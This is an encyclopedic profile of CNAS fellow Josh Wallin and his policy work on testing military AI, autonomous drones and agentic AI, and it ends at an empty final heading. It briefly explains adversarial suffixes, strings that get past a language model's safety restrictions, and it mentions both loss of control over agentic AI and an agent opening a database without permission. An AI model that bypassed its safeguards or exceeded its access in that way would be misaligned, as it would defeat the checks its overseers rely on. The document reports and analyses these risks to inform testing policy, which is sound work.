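# Josh Wallin: career path and work on military AI testing at the Center for a New American Security

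## How did Josh Wallin come to work on military AI testing at CNAS?

Josh Wallin is a computer engineer and a fellow in the Defense Program of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington national security think tank. He studies how the US military can test artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems well enough to trust them. Autonomous systems are machines that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Wallin came to the subject from software and aerospace engineering, through a fellowship at the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025. He was at CNAS by May 2023. Little about this path is public, and most of it comes from a short CNAS biography that gives no dates.

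### Testing and assurance

Test and evaluation (T&E) covers the trials and analysis a military uses to decide whether a system works, is safe and is fit for its mission. Verification, one part of that work, means checking a system against its written specification, while validation means checking the specification against the real need. A camera specified to spot trucks in daylight passes verification if it does so, but fails validation if the unit that ordered it operates at night. Assurance, the broader goal, is justified confidence that a system will behave as intended, based on evidence from across its life.

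This kind of checking works well for software with fixed rules. Suppose an aircraft alarm must sound below 500 feet. An engineer can read the rule in the code, test it at 499, 500 and 501 feet, and have good reason to trust it at 300. The truck-spotting camera is harder to check if it was trained on thousands of photographs, because no line of its code defines a truck. It may find nearly every truck in the test pictures and then miss one under snow, which the engineer could not have predicted by reading the code. Adding snowy pictures to the tests would cover snow, but the engineer still wouldn't know what other conditions could make the camera miss a truck.

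### Education and engineering posts

Wallin earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and Spanish at Iowa State University and a master's in computer science at Northeastern University. He was an engineering intern at NASA and at the aviation systems maker Collins Aerospace, and a software engineer at the academic publisher John Wiley & Sons. CNAS lists these employers but does not describe his projects or say whether the internships came before or after his master's degree.

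Neither CNAS nor *Joshua Wallin*, his author page at the national security publication Lawfare, explains his move from engineering into defense policy. His internships may have led to his later work on testing, though this is inference. Aerospace engineers have spent decades showing regulators that flight software will not fail dangerously, and he could easily have picked up that way of thinking as an intern at NASA or Collins. The Lawfare page repeats much of the CNAS text word for word and omits the engineering jobs, so it adds little independent confirmation.

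### The Joint Staff

Wallin's last post before CNAS was as a technology and national security fellow on the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer and the president's principal military adviser. The Joint Staff's officers and civilians work on strategy, plans and the equipment the services will need when they fight together, but the organization does not command troops.

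According to CNAS, Wallin's task there was to assess how emerging technologies would affect the future Joint Force, meaning the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services operating as one. CNAS does not name the technologies, any study he produced, or the program that placed him. Another Joint Staff official's career gives some idea of the setting. CNAS's *Joe Schuman* describes work on modernizing the process by which the DoD sets military requirements, and time in the staff's innovation group as its lead for Replicator, a DoD effort to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems quickly. Wallin may have had nothing to do with either, but a fellow there studying new technology would have been close to the people who set requirements, and testers can only check a system against the requirements set for it.

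The fellowship is the only documented step between Wallin's software work and his writing about defense. It makes his later move to a think tank fairly unsurprising, though his reasons for it are unknown.

### The post at CNAS

CNAS gives no start date for Wallin. The earliest dated record of him there is from May 17, 2023, when CNAS (2023) published staff reactions to the Senate testimony that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had given the day before. Wallin was already a fellow in the Defense Program, and he argued that the hearing had underlined the need for a useful regulatory regime that drew on the lessons of social media.

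The Defense Program mostly studies conventional military questions. CNAS's job notice, *Senior Fellow / Fellow / Associate Fellow, Defense Program*, described the program's subject as what competition with China and Russia means for US strategy, operations, budgets and institutional reform. The program also studies AI and the future of war, and has a gaming lab. Its director is Stacie Pettyjohn, who held that post when CNAS (2024) announced three new fellows for the program in November 2024.

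Wallin's own research is part of the AI Safety and Stability project, which spans several CNAS programs. CNAS (2022) launched the project on August 17, 2022, about nine months before his first dated appearance. In the announcement, Paul Scharre, then the think tank's director of studies, called AI "powerful but brittle", meaning that a system can perform well in familiar conditions and fail badly outside them. CNAS was also concerned that one country's decisions on military AI affect other countries and can leave all of them less secure. It wanted better assurance, norms for responsible adoption, and confidence-building measures, such as notifications or exchanges of data, that make rival states less likely to misread each other.

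The project began with three lines of work: preventing catastrophic AI failures, compute governance (using controls on computing hardware to steer AI development), and improving the DoD's processes for ensuring "safe, secure, and trusted AI". Wallin's work clearly fits the third line best. CNAS does not assign staff to particular lines, but it describes his focus as technology and policy "to strengthen testing and verification of safety-critical AI systems", and his 2025 reports are about military testing.

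CNAS writes in Wallin's biography that he seeks to improve the adoption of AI "across industry", which is odd because his main subject is the military. The RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event, carried a version that adds the DoD. The two overlap, since the DoD buys or adapts much of its AI from commercial firms.

The project has since grown, and by December 2025, when CNAS (2025) announced three new hires for it, "Safety" in its name had become "Security". The agenda in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* now also includes Chinese decision-making on AI, US economic tools, and the risk of losing control of agentic AI, meaning AI that uses software tools to plan and carry out multistep tasks with limited human direction. The wording on trusted military AI is almost the same as in 2022. Of the 13 experts on that page, only Wallin and Pettyjohn are listed as members of the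 Defense Program. Military testing is a small part of the project, which now spends much of its effort on chips and competition with China.

According to CNAS, the project's funder in 2022 was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and still supports the project. It also recorded a three-year grant of $5,149,398 to CNAS for work on AI policy and governance, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. The project's name does not appear in the grant record, but the grant probably paid for at least part of the project.

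### First arguments: testing as something rivals could share

Wallin's earliest published comments at CNAS on military AI appeared in a collection of staff responses to a June 2023 op-ed by Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, on the Pentagon's approach to AI (CNAS, 2023). Wallin gave the DoD credit for presenting itself as a responsible user of autonomous systems, but he wanted it to go further. He wrote that methods for testing AI were still maturing, and that the United States and China would both gain if their engineers exchanged technical information about them. He did not think the United States would lose its military edge by doing so.

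Two of his colleagues, commenting on the same page, were less hopeful. Bill Drexel pointed out that China had not yet promised to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, and saw no sign that it wanted to cooperate further. Michael Depp doubted that Hicks's challenge to Beijing would achieve much, and thought it was really aimed at America's partners. Both doubted that China would take part in shared testing, though neither disputed that shared methods would be useful.

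Wallin made the full case that November in *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023), a Lawfare article written with Andrew Reddie, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on nuclear weapons policy and AI governance. *Time to Act* starts with past accidents. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile came down in Pakistan, which India said was a mistake, and raised fears of retaliation. Later that year a missile exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine, and at first nobody was sure whose it was. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to believe it. Wallin and Reddie do not blame AI for any of these incidents, but they argue that AI in targeting, early warning and decision support could make such close calls more common, and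 that a badly tested system could start one.

Wallin and Reddie give two reasons AI is hard to test. Engineers can form a mental picture of how traditional software behaves and design tests around it, which is harder to do with AI. AI systems also have more "corner cases", new situations in which they behave unexpectedly. Their example is the adversarial suffix, which a tester relying on common sense would never think to try. It is a string of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that a user adds to a request to bypass a language model's safety restrictions.

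The other difficulty, the "specification problem", arises before any test begins, when somebody has to turn a broad goal into precise rules that a tester can check. A speed limit is easy to write down, but fairness and compliance with international law are not, because they have no agreed mathematical definition. Even if a system is perfectly predictable, a tester may therefore run every trial correctly and still not know whether it does what a commander or a court would require.

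The proposal to cooperate with China depends on separating assurance from capability. Wallin and Reddie observe that AI companies publish much of their safety research while keeping model designs and training data secret, and they think states could do the same. Neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most modern AI, have a similar basic structure whether they process medical scans or intelligence reports. A method for testing one can therefore often be adapted to another, and its inventor can publish it without revealing how the tested system was built. On this view, high-level rules, such as respect for international law, are the safest material to share, while low-level specifications are riskier because they reveal more about what gives a weapon its advantage.

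Wallin and Reddie concede that safety and performance work often overlap, which limits that separation. In weapons the overlap is large, because reliability is a military asset. If an American method helps Chinese engineers find and fix the faults in a targeting system, the system becomes less likely to hit the wrong target and more likely to hit the right one. Wallin and Reddie could reply that a rival's malfunctioning missile is the greater danger, and their opening examples support that reply. But it would support only the claim that the benefits of sharing outweigh the risks, while what Wallin had written in June was closer to saying that sharing has no downside.

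The article cites nuclear arms control as evidence that enemies can share technical information. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, and its parties agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites. Seismic monitoring and on-site inspection followed in 1990. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and required the two sides to exchange data every six months. New START, a later treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, required similar exchanges. After it broke down, the United States continued to publish some information about its arsenal, and Russia promised to keep giving notice of missile launches.

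These cases show that hostile governments can keep a technical channel open for years, but they are a weaker model for AI testing. Inspectors can count missiles and use seismometers to estimate the size of distant explosions. The United States has no comparable way to check whether China ran its agreed tests on a piece of classified software, or whether the version it fielded is the one that passed. Wallin and Reddie acknowledge a different limit, that AI will spread far more widely than nuclear weapons did and will bring in new actors.

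They are also wary of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear watchdog, which some people had proposed as a model for AI computing power. They would prefer a body with universal membership and no built-in division between countries that have the technology and countries that do not. But they would borrow the agency's procedures for handling incidents. More than 150 countries have users on its emergency exchange system, through which a government can send an urgent warning or ask for help. With an AI equivalent, a government could quickly tell a neighbor that a drone had malfunctioned and was not attacking, or alert other operators to a flaw that their own systems might share. This seems the most practical idea in the article, because a government could use it without disclosing how it tests its systems.

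The paper recommends that existing institutions write the standards themselves. It praises the way engineers, companies and governments jointly develop the technical rules of the internet, and warns that a body with one vote per country could pull decisions in another direction. Its preferred venue is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission already writes AI standards on matters such as data quality and how to assess the performance of machine learning. The choice of a civilian forum follows from the paper's view that militaries will mostly adapt commercial AI and cannot treat its safety as a separate military problem.

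## What does Wallin say the Pentagon should change in testing AI?

In 2023 Wallin asked what the United States could share with rivals about testing AI. His two 2025 reports cover how the DoD tests its own systems. The first, CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), came out in March. Wallin credits the DoD with a long record of fielding advanced technology safely, but argues that AI and autonomous systems strain its test and evaluation in new ways because their decisions are hard to explain and depend heavily on training data. Testing one version of a system may therefore tell testers little about the next version if it was trained on different data.

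Wallin divides his findings between system development and testing, and makes four recommendations on each. The executive summary does not describe his research method, which makes his evidence harder to judge than his reasoning.

### Changes during development

The DoD first needs a way to recognize the programs that need special attention. Wallin would have it list the characteristics that make a system unusually hard to assure or maintain. Opaque decisions and sensitivity to training data are obvious candidates. A program that matched the list could get extra resources and oversight early, when mistakes are easiest to fix. Wallin rejects a broad definition of AI because it would include old, well-understood automation, such as an ordinary autopilot. He also rejects asking vendors and program offices (the teams that manage a purchase) to declare AI themselves, because that depends on the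 vendor's judgment and candor.

The list would also spare simpler systems from unnecessary tests. At the report's launch on April 9, CNAS's *Virtual Event* (2025), Wallin said he worried about the DoD "getting bogged down in process". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he said an AI system for personnel administration, for example, should not have to pass the same tests as a weapon.

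His second recommendation is that contracts require vendors to disclose their design techniques and engineering practices, including which parts of a system use AI that raises new assurance problems. Otherwise, testers may encounter "hidden AI" and check a learned component as if it followed fixed rules.

The DoD has since adopted a related rule for a different purpose, which is to make components easier to replace. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told program managers to obtain enough documentation for outside companies to connect their own components without the main contractor's help. But a description of a component's inputs and outputs does not show testers how its maker trained it.

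Wallin also wants the services to place operators alongside developers early in a program, so that a drone crew, for example, can object to a design before changing it becomes expensive. The fourth recommendation is to make systems explainable to those operators from the start. Machine learning can produce tactics that no person taught it, and these may improve performance but make testers and operators unwilling to use the system. Developers might add a display of the system's planned next action, or give up some performance for behavior that a crew can anticipate.

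### The dogfighting program

At the launch, Wallin gave the example of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Companies in the program trained AI agents to fight other aircraft at close range. CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare* recounts that the AI won all five of its simulated dogfights against a human pilot. DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, with an experienced test pilot aboard who could switch the AI off. According to Wallin, many of the "novel behaviors" that had excited the developers in simulation made test pilots shut off the AI and end the test.

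On this account, the AI was flying as it had been trained to in a simulator, where it was rewarded for winning and no one could die. An agent trained that way might learn, for instance, to fly straight at its opponent for an early shot. A pilot in the real aircraft cannot tell whether the software will avoid the collision, and so has good reason to take over. The simulation measured whether the AI could win, but not whether a person would let it continue. Asking test pilots to review the simulated fights might have fixed that, but more accurate physics would not have. CSBA also mentions that the AI had "perfect" data in the trials, which real sensors do not provide, a separate weakness that better modeling could address.

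Later flights went better than Wallin's brief account suggests. The ACE team flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One (2024), and two pilots stayed aboard for safety during the September dogfighting test. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reported that the safety pilots never had to take over. The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School told reporters that the agents "performed well in general". Breaking Defense (2024) described the team's work to build safety rules into the AI pilot. The magazine's account of Wallin's remarks gives no dates, so he may have been talking about earlier flights. If so, engineers fixed the problem only after it had disrupted expensive live tests, which still supports his case for consulting operators sooner.

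The same story appears in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that twice refers to CNAS work on testing without giving a title. The passage on ACE almost certainly draws on *Safe and Effective*. The other reference, to a report on "best practices", could mean the same report or the model practices for military AI testing that CNAS (2024) released that December. The memo uses the dogfighting case to argue that the DoD should measure how people and AI perform together, as well as how the AI performs alone. It also calls the pilots' interventions premature. Wallin did not make that judgment in his reported remarks, and a test pilot who switches off a system not yet shown to be safe may be doing the job well.

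### Changes in testing

Simulation remains central to Wallin's plan. He wants the DoD to give testers and contractors common, validated modeling and simulation tools so that each program does not build its own. These could include models of the environment, friendly forces and enemy threats. Two competing drones could then face the same simulated jammer, so their results would be comparable. But an error in a shared model would affect every program that used it, so someone would have to keep checking the tools against live trials.

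Wallin also recommends that program offices, testers and operators start talking early and keep revising their measures of success. A good technical score does not guarantee a useful system. For example, a detector might find 95 of 100 vehicles in a set of test images but be useless in the field because it produces too many false alarms. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found a similar problem across the DoD and recommended that testers have a say in the strategy for buying a weapon. The DoD agreed to that recommendation, but by August 2026 it had addressed none of the 13 in the audit, according to a letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

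Wallin wants the DoD to turn its ethical principles on AI, which it calls Responsible AI, into performance measures, to address the specification problem he described in 2023. For example, under the principle of "equitability", one measure for a system that identifies combatants might be a maximum difference in error rates between groups of civilians who dress differently. Policy offices would write such measures with engineers, and testers would share case studies, gradually building the kind of experience they already have with crewed aircraft.

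The January 2026 strategy changed the principles themselves. Under the heading of Responsible AI, it ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" and contract language permitting "any lawful use" of AI services. Objectivity must also be translated into measures, but the DoD now has fewer people to do that work. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the DoD's Responsible AI office began developing clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order.

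The last recommendation would loosen some safety rules for testing drones. Test safety policies for crewed aircraft protect the people inside, but a drone that crashes on an empty range mostly costs money. If safety policy reflected that difference, testers could accept more crashes and learn faster. They would still need to protect people on the ground, and large drones are expensive to lose.

Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was on the launch panel with Wallin and was more worried about haste. He said that if the United States fielded AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, it would discover in battle that some systems did not work as intended, while the enemy was trying to defeat them. He also thought that testing had to continue after fielding. The military used to upgrade major software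 every couple of years, with time for several rounds of tests, but AI may need updates within hours or days during a war. He suggested training people in combat units to test updates themselves. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, published in September, Shanahan (2025) called for a framework covering both the development and the use of such systems.

### Autonomous systems that meet in the field

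Wallin's second report, CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), published on May 8, is about how autonomous systems that each pass their own tests may still fail when they operate together. Human crews can improvise because they share training and can talk to each other. When it released the report, CNAS (2025) explained that autonomous systems cannot coordinate informally, so developers have to program the coordination in advance, even when the systems come from different vendors.

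Wallin illustrates the danger with a fictional battle in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers. These drones can circle an area before diving onto a target. As they approach, one identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it with high confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from contacting a human, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

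One possible rule is to trust the surveillance drone, assuming it has the best sensors. That could kill friendly troops if the closer view is the correct one. Another is to call off the attack whenever any system reports a friendly vehicle, which protects those troops but may let a real tank escape. An enemy could also exploit this rule by disguising tanks as friendly vehicles. If the drones have no common rule, one may attack while the other leaves, even though the commander wanted both to attack to be sure of disabling the target. Wallin does not choose between these options.

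A better radio link would not resolve the disagreement, because the drones could exchange conclusions that still conflict. Comparing their confidence levels would also be unsafe. If one maker's software is right 99 times out of 100 when it reports high confidence, and the other's only 80 times, the two reports should be given different weight. That difference would be unknown unless somebody had tested both on the same material, which is a good reason for the shared simulation tools that Wallin again recommends here.

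Existing technical standards mainly cover how machines exchange information. Wallin proposes adding behavioral standards, the machine equivalent of the tactics and procedures that human operators learn. These would include automatic ways to "deconflict" movement and fires, so that systems don't collide or shoot one another. Similarly, when two airliners are on a collision course, their warning systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. If each manufacturer had written its own rule, both might climb. A standard for fires might forbid a drone to attack while a friendly system is inside the blast area. Someone would still have to make the hard choice in the tank case, but they would make it before the battle, and testers could check that both drones followed it.

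Wallin organizes this work with a "system interoperability continuum", which classifies systems by how well they operate with one another, and illustrates it with military case studies. Under his approach, service leaders would connect programs early when war plans assume that their systems will fight together. Testers would later certify that the systems were interoperable enough, under policies coordinated between testing authorities. Ten types of system form 45 possible pairs, and 100 form 4,950, so testing every pair quickly becomes impractical. Common standards would make the work more manageable, because testers could check each system against the same rules and save joint trials for the combinations most likely to meet.

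Part of the problem is already visible in Ukraine, where Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes friendly fire and radio interference when hundreds of systems operate at once. Most of those drones still have human pilots, so the war does not yet show how often autonomous systems would make conflicting decisions. In War on the Rocks, some industry leaders who sell autonomy also call for shared definitions and standard technical layers. Wallin's behavioral standards would go further by limiting what a vendor's product may decide to do.

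### What the DoD did next

In September 2025 the Department of Defense's office for developmental testing, which covers trials while a system is still in design, issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. It covers many of the same topics as Wallin's work, including interoperability, opaque AI components and teamwork between people and machines. Its methods include simulation and assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too vague to test. The overlap does not show that Wallin influenced the guidebook, since testers already knew about these problems.

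The guidebook is explicitly advisory, so a program office can ignore it. It also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, such as software that recommends targets to a human analyst, though *Safe and Effective* deals with AI as well as autonomous machines.

The DoD also shrank the office that independently oversees operational testing, the realistic trials that show whether a weapon works when ordinary troops use it. On May 27, 2025, less than three weeks after Wallin had called on testing authorities to coordinate, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the cut as removing redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of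 weapons, and he promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Senator Warren's office, quoting a June 2026 GAO audit, gave a higher starting figure of 126 authorized civilian positions, probably because it counted posts rather than people. The testing office went from overseeing 265 programs to 173. Some remaining staff told GAO that they now had to cover kinds of warfare in which they lacked expertise, and GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), Schmidt and Guertin, two former directors of the office, also objected to losing experienced testers just as the military was turning to AI.

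The cut does not rule out Wallin's proposals, since the armed services still have their own test teams and many of the proposals concern contracts and engineering. It hurts his plan for interoperability more. Each service can test its own drones, but judging whether an Army drone and a Navy drone can share airspace requires an office above both services, and that office now has far fewer people.

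The January 2026 strategy went further in favoring speed. It lists T&E among the "blockers" the DoD must eliminate, and requires officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board can waive requirements not set in law, which would include most of Wallin's recommendations unless Congress enacts them. Other parts of the strategy are closer to what he recommends, such as faster work on simulation and feedback from operators within days. Congress has authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a subcommittee to oversee AI. As of August 2026, the DoD had missed its deadlines for all three, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

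Hegseth's impatience has some basis. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter that first flew a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. That works for cheap drones with human pilots, because soldiers can stop using a bad one. But the United States fielded Switchblade drones quickly too, and they performed poorly in Ukraine because early tests had not prepared them for the electronic warfare there. Steckler concludes that the DoD should modernize testing and match it to each system, a view close to Wallin's.

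### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) propose a more demanding standard in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that safety engineering depends on a risk threshold, a level of danger above which somebody must act. An early proposal for nuclear power, for example, set an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set such limits, and want military AI to meet the standards that already apply to other safety-critical systems. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of using a race with China to justify weakening those standards. They do not direct this criticism at Wallin.

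Wallin's reports offer a partial answer. His proposals on metrics, disclosure and simulation would help turn a threshold into a measurement for a particular system, and a threshold has no effect until someone does that. But in his recommendations he does not specify how much failure is too much or who should decide. A program office could follow all eight recommendations in *Safe and Effective* and still field a system that Khlaaf and Myers West would consider too dangerous.

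Adopting a threshold would also make testing much harder. If officials allowed no more than one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials to be 95 percent confident that a system met the limit, even if it made no mistakes. They might have to start again after retraining the system. Few programs could afford that many live trials, so most would have to be simulated, and the results would be reliable only to the extent that the simulation resembled real combat.

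## What has Wallin said about AI agents, industry and AI in war?

Since his two testing reports of spring 2025, Wallin has commented on a wider range of military AI topics, mostly in interviews and with co-authors. His latest report, *Behind the Front Line*, written with Carlton Haelig, came out on September 30, 2026. CNAS summarizes it as a study of near-term opportunities to integrate agentic AI across the DoD. That scope is broad because most of the department's people work in offices, depots and headquarters, where an agent would handle documents and data rather than control weapons.

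### What counts as an agent

Companies disagree about what an AI agent is. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports that some firms mean software that coordinates tools and workflows by itself, while others stress a conversational interface built on a large language model. Some definitions require the system to learn from feedback, and others would include rule-based automation behind a chat window. CSIS wants the US government to ignore marketing language and define agents by their operational context.

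Wallin faced a similar problem with the term "AI" in *Safe and Effective*, where he preferred a list of troublesome characteristics to a broad definition. A list would suit agents too. Suppose two vendors each sell an "agent" that orders spare parts for trucks. One follows a script that orders 20 filters whenever stock falls below ten, which is as easy to test as an altitude alarm. The other reads maintenance records, predicts what will break, picks a supplier and sends the order. If it gets each step right 99 times out of 100, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 82 percent of the time. Even when the order is correct, the tester would have to check how the agent arrived at it, because the agent might have opened a database without permission.

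A supply clerk can catch a bad order before anyone ships it, but in other jobs waiting for a human check can do more harm. Shanahan predicted "agentic cyber defenses deployed against agentic cyber attacks" in Breaking Defense's *Chinese use of Claude AI for hacking will drive demand for AI* (2025). A defender who has to approve every step may lose to an attacker who doesn't. Agents are therefore especially tempting where people have the least time to supervise them, and testers would need stronger evidence before approving those uses.

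### Government and industry

On November 12, 2025, Breaking Defense's editor-in-chief, Aaron Mehta, and its AI specialist, Sydney Freedberg, interviewed Wallin in the video *Who will lead on military AI, the government or industry?* They asked whether the government could lead or would have to follow companies. The outlet's written introduction does not include his answer. His earlier work suggests a division of labor in which companies build most of the technology and the government uses its contracts to learn how they built it.

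The DoD's contracts with AI companies in July 2025 show why that would be difficult. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI's contract was worth up to $200 million, and that the DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day. That office also sets the department's AI standards, so it could in principle require companies to meet them before it buys their products. But these companies develop general-purpose models for a huge civilian market and keep most of their training data secret. They have less reason to accept intrusive terms than a contractor whose only customer is the military.

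General-purpose models also make validation harder. Testers can check whether a missile does its stated job, but the same language model may summarize supply reports and compare plans of attack. Approval for the first task would be little evidence that the model can do the second, so testers would have to assess each use separately, as well as retest each new version.

CNAS lists a news article about the contracts under Wallin's name. According to the headline, a "former defense employee" said xAI was a late addition. Wallin used to work at the DoD, but the listing does not identify him as that source. He probably did not write the article, since CNAS also puts his name on interviews that other outlets produced.

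### AI in current wars

Wallin took part in three other Breaking Defense videos that autumn, with Mehta, Freedberg and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS. The first, dated October 22 in CNAS's *The Pentagon Is Using Artificial Intelligence Right Now. Here's How* (2025), dealt with the DoD's current uses of AI. A week later the panel discussed how much AI Ukraine was really using on the battlefield and how the DoD was learning from foreign wars. According to CNAS's *How Are China, Ukraine and the U.S. Actually Using Military AI?* (2025), the panel also discussed why China's civilian data might not help the country much in a conflict. For instance, a model trained on peacetime street cameras might fail to recognize a camouflaged vehicle seen from a drone. That doubt fits Wallin's concern about training data, but CNAS does not attribute it to any one panelist.

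On April 2, 2026, Wallin discussed the war against Iran on the BBC. CNAS's *The Role of AI in the War against Iran* (2026) describes the topic as the use of AI in warfare and concerns about it, but does not include his opinions.

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the war, had shown AI to be "at the heart of American warfighting". US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps officers select targets. An officer who accepts a bad recommendation from this kind of software can kill the wrong people, but the software appears to fall outside the DoD's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

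Testing such a system properly would mean testing the officers too. Suppose it proposes 60 targets an hour and one officer reviews them all, which leaves a minute for each. Testers could plant known errors among the proposals and count how many the officer catches at that pace. If the officer caught nearly all of them at ten targets an hour but only half at 60, the human check would be much weaker in a fast campaign, even with the same software. This follows from Wallin's advice to involve operators early, though he has not published a test of this kind.

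### The outlook for 2030

Wallin's most specific public remarks from this period are in Breaking Defense's third video, *What to expect from military AI in 2030* (November 6, 2025). According to the outlet, the experts expected that the biggest advances might come in logistics, intelligence and decision-making, not from "killer robots". Freedberg pointed to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a DoD effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services, and to the Joint Fires Network, which is meant to help identify and prioritize targets. He compared the process to "Amazon recommendations, except for bombing things".

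Wallin cautioned that machines that move through the physical world remain hard to build. He ranked the air as the easiest environment and the sea as somewhat harder, and said that "ground has been very difficult" because it is cluttered and changes quickly. An aircraft at altitude has few obstacles to avoid, while a submersible loses satellite navigation and most radio contact underwater. A ground vehicle has to tell tall grass from a ditch, and the road it used yesterday may have a crater in it today. Even in the air, another aircraft can make the task difficult, as test pilots in the dogfighting program found.

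His ranking also has consequences for testing. Engineers can simulate the air around a wing fairly accurately, but they have more trouble simulating mud, rubble and frightened civilians. The common simulation tools that Wallin recommends would therefore probably replace more live trials for aircraft than for ground vehicles, which may still need many live trials even after doing well in simulation.

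According to Breaking Defense, US forces still have a long way to go in deciding how drone wingmen, uncrewed submersibles and autonomous ground vehicles should help troops, and in testing them. They have to make at least some of those decisions before the tests, because the same flight could count as a success or a failure depending on the drone's job. A drone wingman carrying extra missiles has to survive long enough to fire them, while a decoy may succeed by getting shot down.

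### Standards, allies and China

Three days before the 2030 video, Wallin, Jacob Stokes and Paul Scharre published an op-ed in Breaking Defense, *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025). Stokes, a former White House adviser, is deputy director of the CNAS program on the Indo-Pacific. President Donald Trump had just met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, and the three saw an opening for diplomacy. They complained that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on the private sector and largely avoided the question of how militaries should use AI. They urged Trump to build on the previous administration's work, which included a declaration on military AI that more than 50 countries had joined.

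Wallin and his co-authors began by proposing that the United States and its allies share AI models, write common technical standards, adopt the same good practices in testing and align their policies on AI in weapons. Japan, South Korea, Australia and NATO members are investing in military AI that will have to work with American systems. The co-authors also wanted Washington to change rules that block technology sharing even with close allies, and to help allies protect their AI from hacking and manipulation. Wallin's earlier work on interoperability had focused on systems from different makers and military services, and these proposals extend it to systems from different countries. Interoperability between countries would be harder to achieve because allies may have different legal rules on when a machine can attack, which a shared data format cannot resolve.

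Next, they wanted the State Department to use the declaration to share information on how to ensure that AI-enabled weapons perform as designed. They argued that accidents could harm civilians, escalate a crisis or turn the public against military AI, and so slow its adoption. They also thought other militaries might adopt American practices if the United States offered them first. Two months later, the DoD listed its own testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, which made that argument harder to make.

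In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, a promise that Bill Drexel had found missing in 2023. Wallin, Stokes and Scharre's main proposal on China was for Trump and Xi to bring other nuclear powers into the agreement and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it. Britain and France had already made similar statements.

The op-ed proposes narrower cooperation with China than Wallin did in 2023, when he wanted American and Chinese engineers to exchange technical information on testing. It calls for cooperation on shared AI security risks, but the only example it develops is nuclear, and it discusses joint work on testing mainly in connection with allies. He may have become less hopeful about China, or the change may reflect his co-authors' views or the timing of the summit.

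A promise about nuclear launch decisions would also not cover some of the dangers he described with Andrew Reddie. A human could make the final decision while relying on an AI early warning system that had mistaken something harmless for incoming missiles. The promise would be hard to verify too, because an inspector might confirm that a launch requires a human order but would have trouble finding out whether the person giving it could independently check the warning. The three leave these details to governments.

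### Speed and safety

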